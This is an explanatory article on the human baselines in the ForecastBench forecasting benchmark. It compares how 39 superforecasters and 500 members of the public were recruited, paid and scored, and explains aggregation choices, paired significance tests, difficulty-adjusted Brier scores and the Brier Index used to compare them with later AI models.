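# The human baselines in ForecastBench: superforecasters and the general public

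## Who were the two human groups, and how were their forecasts collected?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched ForecastBench in 2024 as an ongoing test of how accurately AI models predict real events. Every two weeks, FRI publishes a new set of questions about future events, such as whether a share price will be higher in a month's time. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, answer with probabilities, and FRI scores the answers as the events play out. Because the outcomes lie in the future, they can't be in any model's training data. Older forecasting tests reused questions that had already resolved, so they went out of date once newer models had trained on news of the outcomes.

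Ranking models against each other doesn't show whether any of them forecasts as well as a person. In July 2024, FRI therefore recruited 500 members of the general public and 39 superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts, to answer the same questions as the models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that having both groups on the leaderboard lets FRI compare a model with both average and expert human performance.

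In *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) would repeat the human surveys periodically. The leaderboard still uses the 2024 answers. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, stresses this in *Not So Fast* (July 2026). Those answers matter more now than when FRI collected them. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), FRI calls its benchmark the only one that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. If so, claims about that comparison depend heavily on forecasts that 39 people made over nine days.

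### Superforecasters, questions and scores

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead in the early 2010s. The project entered thousands of volunteers in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Each year it put the most accurate, roughly the top 2%, into teams together. Mellers and colleagues reported in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) that these people stayed accurate in later years. If they had only been lucky, as some in a field of thousands will be, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average, but it mostly didn't. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, likewise describe a growing body of research suggesting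 that forecasting skill is a stable trait.

FRI draws its questions from two kinds of source. Market questions come from platforms where people already bet on or forecast the event: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket or the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One Metaculus question from the July 2024 round was whether the Cavendish banana would fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. FRI favours actively traded questions because they tend to be better written, and it asks for a single probability on each.

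Software creates each dataset question by filling in a template from a data series. For example, will the daily average temperature at the Abbeville weather station in France be higher on some later date than on the day forecasts are due? The series come from ACLED (a database of protests and armed conflict), DBnomics and FRED (two collections of mostly economic data), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance. Each dataset question needs eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead.

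Every question also has a freeze value. For a market question, this is the crowd's forecast on the day FRI created the question set. For a dataset question, it is the latest figure in the series at that time. FRI creates the set about ten days before forecasts are due, so the freeze value is slightly out of date by the deadline.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question always yields 0.25.

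Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a person believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *f*, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* = *p*. Moving the forecast towards 50% to be safe, or exaggerating it to look bold, makes the expected score worse.

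### The July 2024 round

FRI selected 500 standard questions for the models from a bank of 6,435. It aimed for an equal number from each source and, within each source, an even spread across subjects such as politics, health and sport. In a purely random draw, about half the questions would have been about protests, riots and battles, because ACLED alone supplied 3,220 of the questions in the bank. FRI then added 500 combination questions, each of which pairs two standard questions and asks for the probability of every joint outcome (both happen, only the first, only the second, neither).

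The human question set was a sample of 200 questions from the standard half, chosen to keep roughly the same mix of sources and subjects. It had 100 market questions and 100 dataset questions, according to the conference slides *ForecastBench* by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025). FRI left out the combination questions to save money, because expert time is expensive and a single pair of dataset questions requires 32 probabilities (four joint outcomes at eight dates).

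The human forecasters worked between the freeze date, 12 July 2024, and 21 July, when forecasts were due. Teams with AI models received their 1,000 questions only 24 hours before the deadline, to make it impractical to answer them by hand.

Karger and colleagues describe people and models as having faced the same information environment on the due date. This seems about right for a superforecaster who was still revising on the last day, but less so for someone who took a one-hour survey early in the window. A gunman tried to kill Donald Trump on 13 July, the day after the freeze, and Joe Biden left the presidential race on 21 July, the due date. Early and late answers to any question about American politics could therefore have been based on quite different news.

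Two screenshots from the public survey show what participants saw. The first shows a market question from Metaculus on whether a politician in a G20 country would claim, before 2025, to have lost a major election because of a deepfake (a convincing AI-made image, video or recording). The question was followed by background paragraphs that Metaculus users had evidently written in spring 2023 and nobody had updated. Participants then saw the link to the Metaculus page, the exact conditions for a "yes", the opening and closing dates, and the line "Last recorded value: 29.0%", with a note that this was the community prediction. The page ended with a box for a probability and a larger box for the reasoning behind it.

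The dataset example was about the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh. Participants had to judge whether her Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, would be at least 1% higher on each of the eight dates than on 21 July. Her last recorded rating was 2489, so a 1% rise would be about 25 points. The page gave this rating and explained at some length how Elo ratings work.

So the people were not forecasting blind. On a market question they could see what a crowd of forecasters had thought on 12 July, and the link led to whatever the crowd thought now. A participant with no view on deepfakes could type 29 and move on. FRI ran the models both with and without freeze values, and the like-for-like comparison is with the models that had them. The results tables in the paper obscure this a little, because the column for information provided has only a dash in the rows for the two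 human groups. (The screenshots come from the public survey, but Karger and colleagues write that the superforecasters began with a similar experience, so they very likely saw the freeze values too.)

### The public group

FRI recruited its 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants first took a short survey that collected demographic details and tested them on a few forecasting and comprehension tasks. The main survey ran on Qualtrics, an online survey tool, and took about an hour. Each person received 20 of the 200 questions at random, and each question got an average of 49 answers.

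Twenty questions drawn from an evenly split set come to about ten market questions, with one probability each, and ten dataset questions, with eight each. An hour therefore allows around 40 seconds per probability, including the reading, any searching and the written rationale, for which the survey supplied a separate box at each date. Few people can have researched much, so a public forecast in this dataset is probably best read as a quick reaction to the text on the screen, including the freeze value.

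The pay gave participants little reason to do more. Under the published terms, they earned $5 for the introductory survey, plus a bonus if they forecast well in it. The main survey, which is the one FRI uses, paid a flat $10 regardless of accuracy.

Three quarters of the participants from the general public were under 35 (32.0% were aged 18 to 24 and 43.4% were 25 to 34), and fewer than one in twenty was over 55. Men made up 53.4%. Nearly half of the group described themselves as white, a third as Black and 4.4% as Asian. The most common country of residence was South Africa (31.2%, or 156 people), followed by the United States (15.4%), Poland (9.0%), Portugal (7.8%) and the United Kingdom (4.6%). The rest lived in 30 other countries.

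The public group was made up of people who take online surveys for money. They don't represent the public of any particular country, or of the world, since only 22 of the 500 were Asian. Only 77 lived in the United States, although FRED is the data service of a US central bank branch and a good share of the market questions concern American politics, business or sport. A sample of American adults might have done better on those questions, but the difference could easily be small, because participants saw the crowd's forecast and had 40 seconds for each question.

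FRI's descriptions of the public group vary. Bastani and colleagues refer at one point to an "educated public", but the published tables cover age, gender, ethnicity and country, not education. Karger and colleagues give the plainest description when they refer in passing to people with no or minimal forecasting experience. By that description, the group is a reasonable stand-in for an untrained person making a modest effort, but calling it "the average human" is a stretch.

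It is also unclear how many of the 500 asked a chatbot. By July 2024 anyone could paste a question into ChatGPT, and a survey with some ninety text boxes and a flat fee gave participants a reason to do so. According to the paper's appendix, the superforecaster files leave out a field called "suspected_LLM", which implies that FRI had marked, or meant to mark, public answers that looked machine-written. Karger and colleagues do not define the field, so it is unclear how FRI identified such answers, how many there were and whether it dropped them.

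Some contamination seems likely, so the public baseline may not be purely human. Any contamination probably did not move the public median (the middle public forecast on each question) by much, because the best models that summer were only about as accurate as that median.

### The superforecasters

Karger and colleagues describe the 39 superforecasters as having a strong record of accuracy on diverse geopolitical questions, and elsewhere as experienced forecasters who consistently did well in competitive tournaments. They do not say whose list FRI used to find these people, what level of past accuracy it required, or over how many questions.

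Several details are consistent with FRI having recruited its superforecasters from the pool that began with the Good Judgment Project, though none confirms it. Tetlock is an author of the ForecastBench paper. Good Judgment, which grew out of his project, calls FRI's staff its colleagues, describes the round as a 2024 "engagement", and refers to the human forecasters as "Superforecasters", its capitalised name for its own people. It is also unclear how superforecasters who accepted a nine-day commitment in July might differ from those who would have turned it down.

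FRI collected no demographic details from the 39 superforecasters. Karger and colleagues are "reasonably certain" that the 39 were roughly representative of all superforecasters, and to describe that population they quote figures from Mellers and colleagues (83% men, 74% US citizens, average age 40). But those figures describe the Good Judgment Project's recruits in general and were at least nine years old by the time of the survey, so they are weak evidence about these 39. If the older profile roughly holds, the two groups differed in nationality and age as well as skill, with the Americans concentrated among the superforecasters.

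The superforecasters had nine days to work on Quorum, a platform for multi-stage forecasting tournaments. Each began alone, with 20 random questions from the same 200, and gave a probability and a rationale for each. They were expected to do research, and FRI's data for this group include fields for the search terms they used and the web pages they found useful. The public data have no equivalent fields.

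FRI guaranteed each superforecaster $1,000 and added bonuses for individual accuracy. The guarantee alone comes to $50 for each of the 20 assigned questions, compared with 50 cents a question for members of the public in the main survey. In total, the 39 superforecasters cost FRI at least $39,000, while the 500 members of the public cost about $7,500 plus bonuses. The difference may help explain why FRI didn't give the superforecasters combination questions. It also makes repeating the exercise a nontrivial expense.

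Roughly halfway through the nine days, FRI moved the superforecasters into a group stage, where they could see one another's forecasts and rationales, comment on each question and update their own forecasts. They could also forecast questions beyond their original 20, and many must have done so, because 20 questions each would have produced only about four forecasts per question. The average was eight, which works out to around 40 questions per person.

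The public had no comparable group stage, which affects how a gap between the two groups can be interpreted. If one superforecaster knew that a data series gets revised every August, or had noticed that a question's fine print made "yes" almost impossible, the others on that question could read the point during the group stage and adjust. The resulting forecasts are better informed than solo ones and less independent of each other. If they beat the public's forecasts, the difference is due partly to talent, partly to time and pay, and partly to the discussion, and the July 2024 design gives no way to separate these.

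The group stage may have involved little teamwork. It lasted only four or five days, and the bonuses rewarded only individual accuracy. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* lists superforecaster teaming among the things the benchmark fails to capture.

| | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500, through Prolific and Facebook advertisements | 39, recruitment channel not stated |
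| Pay | $5 plus accuracy bonus (introductory survey), then a flat $10 | $1,000 guaranteed, plus bonuses for individual accuracy |
| Time | About one hour for the main survey | Nine days |
| Questions per person | 20 | 20 assigned, more if they wished |
| Platform | Qualtrics | Quorum |
| Interaction | None | Group stage from about the halfway point: shared forecasts and rationales, comments, updates |
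| Information shown | Question, background, resolution rules, source link, freeze value | Very likely the same, then the other superforecasters' forecasts and reasoning |

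## How were the forecasts combined, and how large was the gap between the groups?

For each question, FRI used the median of a group's probabilities as the group's forecast. It took a separate median for every date of a dataset question, so the question about a chess player's rating has eight superforecaster medians and eight public ones. Karger and colleagues treat each group's median as representative of its overall performance, and ForecastBench doesn't rank any of the 539 people individually.

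The public medians rest on many more answers: at least 40 for every question, against as few as three for the superforecasters.

### Why the choice of a median matters

Suppose three superforecasters put the chance of an event at 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the median's Brier score is 0.01 and the mean's is about 0.06. The median would still be 10% if the third forecaster had said 99%. But the median of three forecasts is also just one person's forecast. If the middle forecaster had said 40%, the group's forecast would have been 40% and its score 0.16.

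Suppose that 40 members of the public answer the same question. Ten say 5%, fourteen say 10%, eight say 50% because they have no idea, and eight say 90%. With 40 answers, the median is halfway between the two middle ones, which are both 10% here. The mean is about 33%, which would score 0.11 if the event doesn't happen. Three of the people who said 10% could switch to 90% without changing the median, although a fourth would raise it to 30%. So a large group's median can stay the same despite quite a lot of careless answers, while two are enough to distort a median of three.

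FRI could instead have used the mean or the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. The geometric mean of odds gives 17% for the three invented superforecasters, between the median and the mean. Karger and colleagues compared the median with geometric means, but they used language models' forecasts on a different set of questions. Every method in that comparison scored within 0.003 of the others.

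*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, compared the median and the mean of the human forecasts. For the superforecasters, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123, which is almost no difference. For the public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. Using the median therefore helped the public much more, and using the mean would have widened the gap between the groups from 0.034 to 0.046. These figures pool all the forecasts, so they differ from FRI's headline scores below.

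This makes sense if the public gave more answers that were far off. When the right forecast is 3%, a careless answer can be 60 points too high but at most three points too low. Such errors don't cancel out, so they pull the mean towards 50% but have little effect on the median.

Another option is extremizing, which means pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. The usual argument is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. If several people each arrive at 80% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would probably be more confident than 80%. One common version raises the odds to a power *d*:

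*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*d*

where *p* is the group's forecast and *p*′ the adjusted one. Alur and colleagues found that the superforecaster median scored best with *d* = 1.72, which turns a forecast of 10% into about 2% and one of 30% into about 19%. So the superforecaster median was somewhat underconfident on these questions.

The improvement was small, though. Extremizing can't have lowered the superforecasters' score of 0.1110 by more than about 0.003, because Bridgewater's system, which scored 0.1076, still beat them at their best value of *d*. Even that overstates the gain to expect in practice, because Alur and colleagues chose this value with the outcomes already known. The public median could have gained more if it was less confident, but they tested only the superforecasters and their own system.

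### The published scores

Karger and colleagues scored the forecasts for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, since the later dates had not yet arrived.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Superforecaster median | Public median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions (422 forecasts) | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.035 |
| Market questions (76 forecasts) | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.015 |
| Overall | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.025 |

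The overall score is the plain average of the scores on dataset and market questions. For the superforecasters, it is (0.118 + 0.074)/2 = 0.096, so one market forecast counts as much as five or six dataset forecasts. Because the groups were closer on market questions, this weighting makes the gap between their overall scores smaller than the 0.034 gap when all forecasts are pooled.

(The counts don't quite fit the even split of 100 market and 100 dataset questions in FRI's conference slides. To produce 422 forecasts over four dates takes at least 106 dataset questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum analyst's recalculation from FRI's public files, counts 90 market questions in the human set, which would leave 110 dataset questions and is probably nearer the mark.)

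The gap between the two groups' scores was 0.025. A forecaster who missed by 31 percentage points on every question would match the superforecasters' overall score, and one who missed by 35 points would match the public median's. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Compared with that, the superforecasters' error was about 62% lower and the public's about 52% lower, so the superforecasters' advantage over the public was modest compared with the public's advantage over always answering 50%.

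The superforecasters' advantage was quite consistent, however. The public median was more accurate on only 22% of questions. Many of the superforecasters' wins must have been small. For example, if one group says 3%, the other says 10% and the event doesn't happen, their scores differ by less than 0.01.

### Why the gap is significant although the intervals overlap

Karger and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.076 to 0.116 for the superforecasters and 0.101 to 0.141 for the public. They also report that the difference between the groups is significant at *p* < 0.001, which is possible even though the intervals overlap.

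Each interval is wide mainly because some questions are much harder than others. In the paper's breakdown by subject, the superforecasters scored 0.001 on health and biology, 0.030 on security and defence, and 0.134 on economics and business. (These figures are rough, since the subject scores average 0.088 when weighted by the number of forecasts, which doesn't match the pooled 0.111.) A different set of questions, with more about share prices and fewer near-certainties, would have made both groups' scores worse, so the gap between them might have stayed about the same.

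FRI used a paired test, which looks at the difference between the groups on each question. Alur and colleagues, who borrowed the method, take the difference in score on every question, shift all the differences so that they average zero, and draw thousands of random samples from them to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Karger and colleagues give the extreme example of one forecaster beating another by the same tiny amount on every question. A paired test will detect that difference, however widely both forecasters' scores vary between questions.

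The gap between two groups can be estimated more precisely when their scores are more strongly correlated, because Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*). The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.010 for each group. If the scores were uncorrelated, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.014, and the observed gap of 0.025 would not be statistically significant. With a correlation of about 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.008, which is roughly what *p* < 0.001 requires. That correlation seems quite plausible because both groups answered the same questions and saw the same background text.

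The test assumes that the questions are independent, and Karger and colleagues warn that this may lead them to overstate their confidence. Some questions clearly aren't independent. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, and a series that jumps in August may still be high in October, so the forecasts for several dates can all be right or wrong together. Karger and colleagues are "somewhat reassured" by the variety of their sources. The standard error would also have to be about two thirds larger than the test implies before the gap lost significance at the 5% level. Correlation between questions probably makes the *p*-value too small, but it is unlikely to make the gap disappear.

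### The derived scores for combination questions

Neither human group forecast the combination questions, so FRI derived each group's answers by multiplying the probabilities for the individual events. If a group's median forecast was 30% for one event and 40% for another, FRI assigned the group 12% for both, 18% for only the first, 28% for only the second and 42% for neither.

On a set that mixes the 200 standard questions with these derived ones, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the public 0.096. Only one of the four joint outcomes can happen, and forecasters who spread probability over all four will usually give each of the other three a fairly low figure. This lowers the average score without showing that people are better at combinations.

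Multiplying is only correct if the two events are unrelated. One of the paper's examples pairs temperatures at two French weather stations. If each has a 50% chance of a warmer day, multiplying gives a 25% chance that both will be warmer, but weather that warms one station often warms the other, so the right answer is higher. A person asked directly about both events could have allowed for this, so Karger and colleagues say the method underestimates human accuracy. It handicaps both groups in the same way. It also adds no new forecasts, so the gap of 0.020 shouldn't count as separate evidence that superforecasters are better.

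### Did either group beat the market price?

Participants could see the crowd's forecast on market questions, so their own forecasts can be tested for improvement over it. Dominus confirms from the files that all 90 market questions in the human set included this forecast, called the freeze value, and that the superforecasters used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

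The original paper's results suggest that the superforecasters added nothing to the crowd's forecasts on market questions. FRI fills in missing answers with an "Imputed Forecaster", which repeats the crowd's forecast from the due date on every market question. It scored 0.073, about the same as the superforecasters' 0.074 and better than the public's 0.089.

But this comparison was provisional. Many market questions had not resolved when Karger and colleagues wrote, and FRI scored forecasts on those against the crowd's latest forecast instead of the outcome. That is a reasonable stopgap for ranking models, because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as a question nears its end. But it heavily favors the crowd in comparisons with people, because it scores the crowd's earlier forecast against the crowd's own later one. For example, the question about Cavendish bananas may stay open until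 2035. If the crowd said 10% in July 2024 and 12% six months later, its July forecast would score 0.0004. A superforecaster who said 3% in July would score 0.0081, about twenty times worse, even if 3% was the better forecast.

The superforecasters pulled ahead as more questions resolved. Dominus finds that on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecaster median scored 0.0830 against 0.1003 for the crowd's forecast on the due date, an edge of 0.0173 (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354, *p* = 0.017). When Dominus puts this edge through FRI's scoring formula, the result matches the superforecasters' market score on the leaderboard to one decimal place.

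Dominus ran the same test on 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI entries, and the superforecasters' result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. That correction seems too harsh here, because people were asking whether superforecasters beat the market long before anyone searched the leaderboard for winners. Still, the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and 57 questions from a single fortnight in one election year is a limited sample.

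Two other analyses found a difference in the same direction. Alur and colleagues compared the groups with the price that FRI had supplied to forecasters, and found scores of 0.074 for the superforecasters and 0.096 for the price (*p* = 0.069). *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint by a group that develops forecasting systems, found a wider margin on 56 market questions. All of these analyses reuse the same medians and largely the same questions, so they aren't independent replications.

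| Analysis | Market questions | Superforecaster median | Public median | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | 76, some scored against the crowd | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.073 (due date) |
| Alur and colleagues | 76 | 0.074 | 0.1035 | 0.096 (as supplied to forecasters) |
| Vaticinus Research | 56 resolved | 0.087 | not given | 0.131 (probably the freeze value) |
| Dominus | 57 resolved | 0.0830 | not given | 0.1003 (due date) |

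The market column varies partly because the analyses use different prices. Across more than 3,000 resolved questions from all of FRI's rounds, Dominus finds that the due-date price scored 0.0767 and the older freeze value 0.0843. The difference could easily have been larger in July 2024, when so much political news broke between the two dates. A superforecaster may only have needed to follow the news to beat the freeze value. The due-date price is harder to beat, which makes Dominus's result more impressive.

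Vaticinus Research also tested whether the superforecasters knew anything that the price didn't already reflect. It compared the fit of a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone with one that also uses the superforecaster median. After a correction for the small sample, adding the median raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 12% on a typical question. So the superforecasters seem to have done more than copy the crowd with small adjustments.

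The public didn't beat the market price in either analysis that compares them. In Alur and colleagues' figures, the public median scored slightly worse than the market price shown to participants. If those figures are right, the group would have scored slightly better by submitting that price every time.

On market questions, Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1035 for the public, while Karger and colleagues report 0.089. The higher figure nearly doubles the gap between the public and the superforecasters, from 0.015 to about 0.030. It is unclear why the two papers differ. Newly resolved questions should have changed the superforecasters' score too, but it is 0.074 in both.

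### What produced the gap?

The groups differed in pay, time and discussion as well as forecasting talent, so we can't tell from the two medians how much of the 0.025 gap is due to talent.

Group size probably helped the public, because a median of 49 answers is less erratic than a median of eight. The benefit may be small, though, because when Alur and colleagues averaged repeated forecasts by their AI system, most of the gain came from the first five forecasts. Before the main survey, FRI disqualified some members of the public for suspicious behaviour, such as answering very quickly or sending many submissions from one internet address. The gap would presumably have been larger without this screening.

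Combining forecasts probably helped the superforecasters as well, so their median is a tougher standard than a typical superforecaster. Vaticinus Research lists individual scores for the 23 who answered at least 20 market questions, ranging from 0.013 to 0.198. Much of that spread must come from differences in which questions they answered. But the three who answered at least 50 of the 56 questions scored 0.099, 0.102 and 0.105, all worse than the group median's 0.087.

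It is harder to judge how much the discussion helped. Good Judgment says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". If so, discussion explains little of the gap, and closer teamwork might have widened it. Good Judgment cites experiments from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. It has a commercial interest in saying that the round understated its forecasters' ability, but the short group stage is consistent with its account.

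The gap between the groups appears larger on dataset questions, perhaps because the public had to do more of its own work there. Market questions came with a crowd forecast, while dataset questions came with only the latest figure. A difference in skill or in time spent could explain the larger gap equally well, since a sensible forecast of a data series often requires finding its history and checking how often it rises, which is hard to do in 40 seconds. But there may be little difference to explain, because if the public's market score was 0.1035, the gap was almost as large on market questions as on dataset questions.

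The superforecasters' earlier records give some reason to think that skill contributed to the gap, because they had beaten other people in tournaments where everyone faced the same rules. But the July 2024 round had no group of ordinary people who were given nine days and $1,000 each, and such a group might have closed a good part of the gap.

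## How can forecasts made in 2024 be compared with models of 2026?

The superforecasters and the public made forecasts only in July 2024, and newer models have answered only later question sets. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, has no questions in common with the superforecasters. A paired test of the two, like the one from July 2024, is therefore impossible.

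Comparing raw Brier scores would be misleading because some fortnights' questions are harder than others'. One set may be mostly near-certainties, while the next may come just before a stock market crash. A model that scores 0.09 on easy questions could well be a worse forecaster than one that scores 0.12 on hard ones. FRI ranked forecasters by raw scores at first, which was fine while they all had the same questions. In October 2025 it switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty.

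### How the difficulty adjustment works

For a market question, FRI measures difficulty by the market's own error. If a forecaster says *f*, the market price on the due date is *m* and the outcome is *o*, the adjusted score is:

(*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. Suppose the market price is 40%, a forecaster gives 55% and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is about 0.20 and the market's is 0.36, so the adjusted score is about −0.16. Anyone who submits the due-date price scores zero. The superforecaster median averages −0.0173, the edge over the due-date price that Dominus calculated from the July 2024 round.

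FRI compares how well the superforecasters did relative to the market in 2024 with how well newer models do relative to it in 2026. This is fair if the crowds on these platforms forecast about as well now as they did then. That is hard to check, because better crowds and easier questions would both improve the crowds' scores. If crowds have improved, perhaps with help from AI, beating them takes more skill in 2026 than it did in 2024.

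The method also assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are, which isn't quite true. If the market gives an event a 3% chance and it doesn't happen, the market's squared error is 0.0009, so even a perfect forecaster can beat it by only that much. If the market had given the same event a 40% chance, the possible gain would be 0.16. Dominus estimates that when the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so forecasters tend to look better relative to the market on harder questions.

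The superforecasters' score comes from 57 resolved questions in one round, while some AI entries have answered up to 3,076 across 33 rounds. This difference could have distorted the human comparison, but when Dominus reweighted the questions humans answered to resemble the full pool, the superforecasters' score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI has to estimate their difficulty from the forecasters' own results. It uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of three parts:

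*b*(*i*, *j*) = *s*(*i*) + *d*(*j*) + *e*(*i*, *j*)

Here *b*(*i*, *j*) is the Brier score of forecaster *i* on question *j*, *s*(*i*) reflects the forecaster's skill (lower is better), *d*(*j*) is the question's difficulty and *e*(*i*, *j*) is the part of the score that *s*(*i*) and *d*(*j*) don't explain. Fitting the model to all the scores at once gives the values of *s* and *d*. A forecaster's adjusted score is the average of their Brier scores after subtracting *d*(*j*) from each.

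An invented example with three forecasters shows how this connects people to models they never met:

| Brier score | 2024 question | 2026 question |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | not asked |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | did not exist | 0.15 |

The superforecasters' raw score was 0.05 better than the newer model's. But the older model answered both questions and scored 0.06 worse on the second, so the second was apparently harder by that amount. The newer model would therefore have scored about 0.09 on the 2024 question, slightly better than the superforecasters.

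The conclusion depends on the older model being equally skilled both times. Suppose its knowledge had gone out of date by 2026, which worsened its score on the second question by 0.02. The second question would then be only 0.04 harder, the newer model would have scored about 0.11 on the first, and the superforecasters would be ahead again.

FRI has a rule that should limit this problem. According to Dominus, it stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. This rule makes the chain of comparisons longer. Every language model that forecast in July 2024 had an earlier cutoff, so the rule excluded all of them by July 2025. Connecting the superforecasters to a system that first competed in 2026 therefore takes at least two models in between, one that forecast alongside the superforecasters and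 another that overlapped with the first and was still eligible in 2026. Each link adds some error, although much of it should average out because FRI has many models at each stage.

FRI also tested the adjustment in simulations, where it knew each forecaster's true skill. Dominus reports that the difficulty-adjusted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.64 for raw Brier scores, and 0.81 and 0.78 for two established alternatives that also score forecasters relative to a reference. The adjustment is clearly better than using raw scores, but a ranking with a correlation of 0.91 across the whole field could still put the top two forecasters in the wrong order, and people now argue about the order at the top.

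### Why the superforecasters' published score keeps changing

Since March 2026, FRI has published its scores as a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. At the time of the post, the superforecasters' overall Brier score of 0.086 converted to an index of about 70.6. A forecaster would get the same index by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. The index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would be on the right side every time and still have an index of only 51.

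Because of the square root, the index rewards exaggeration on a single question, as two readers noticed soon after the post came out. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected index of 70. Kučinskas and colleagues corrected the post and showed that this incentive nearly vanishes with as few as ten independent questions. FRI takes the square root only after averaging over hundreds of questions, so the rankings are the same as with Brier scores.

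Comparisons over time are a bigger problem. An adjusted market score such as −0.0173 has no square root, so FRI first adds back *C*, the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions. The superforecasters' index on market questions is therefore:

100 × (1 − √(*C* − 0.0173))

*C* changes as more questions resolve. It rose by about 37% between April and August 2026, because the market had done worse on the newly resolved questions, and the superforecasters' index fell with it:

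| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, *C* | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI entry's adjusted score | about +0.002 | −0.0220 |
| Best AI entry's Brier Index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

(The AI's adjusted score for April comes from running the formula backwards from its published index.)

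On August's scale, April's best AI entry would have had an index of about 71.8, so the best AI score improved by almost five points between the two months. The published indices show a gain of less than one point for the best AI and a loss of nearly five for the superforecasters, although the superforecasters' forecasts and their edge over the market were the same in both months.

Ratios between forecasters' errors shift in the same way. In April, Good Judgment converted the indices back to Brier scores and noted that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's value of *C*, the same forecasts would have made it about a third larger. Indices from the same date rank forecasters correctly, but the adjusted scores are safer to quote.

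FRI's overall score for the superforecasters also changed, from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 in March 2026. Some of that change may reflect new outcomes, since more of their questions had resolved by then. But the dataset half of the score can change even without new outcomes, because the scoring model re-estimates every question's difficulty as new results arrive.

### The standings from 2024 to 2026

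In the July 2024 round, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, against 0.121 for the public median and 0.096 for the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues found the difference between the model and the superforecasters highly significant. Claude nearly tied with the public overall, but it was better on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.153) and worse on market questions (0.107 against 0.089), even though it had seen the freeze values.

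By October 2025 the public median had dropped from second place to 22nd, partly because many more models had entered and one strong model can fill several places under different prompts. But the best models were now also clearly ahead of the public. The superforecasters still led, with a score of 0.081 to GPT-4.5's 0.101, a gap that Bastani and colleagues describe as modest. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026.

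In March 2026, the projected date for AI to match superforecasters had slipped to March 2027. The best AI systems, from the forecasting company Cassi AI and from xAI, scored 0.103, behind the superforecasters' 0.086. The projected date on the new Brier Index was May 2027, a difference that arose only because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues gave a 95% interval of April 2026 to May 2028, but warned that it covered only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the chance that progress would stop being linear.

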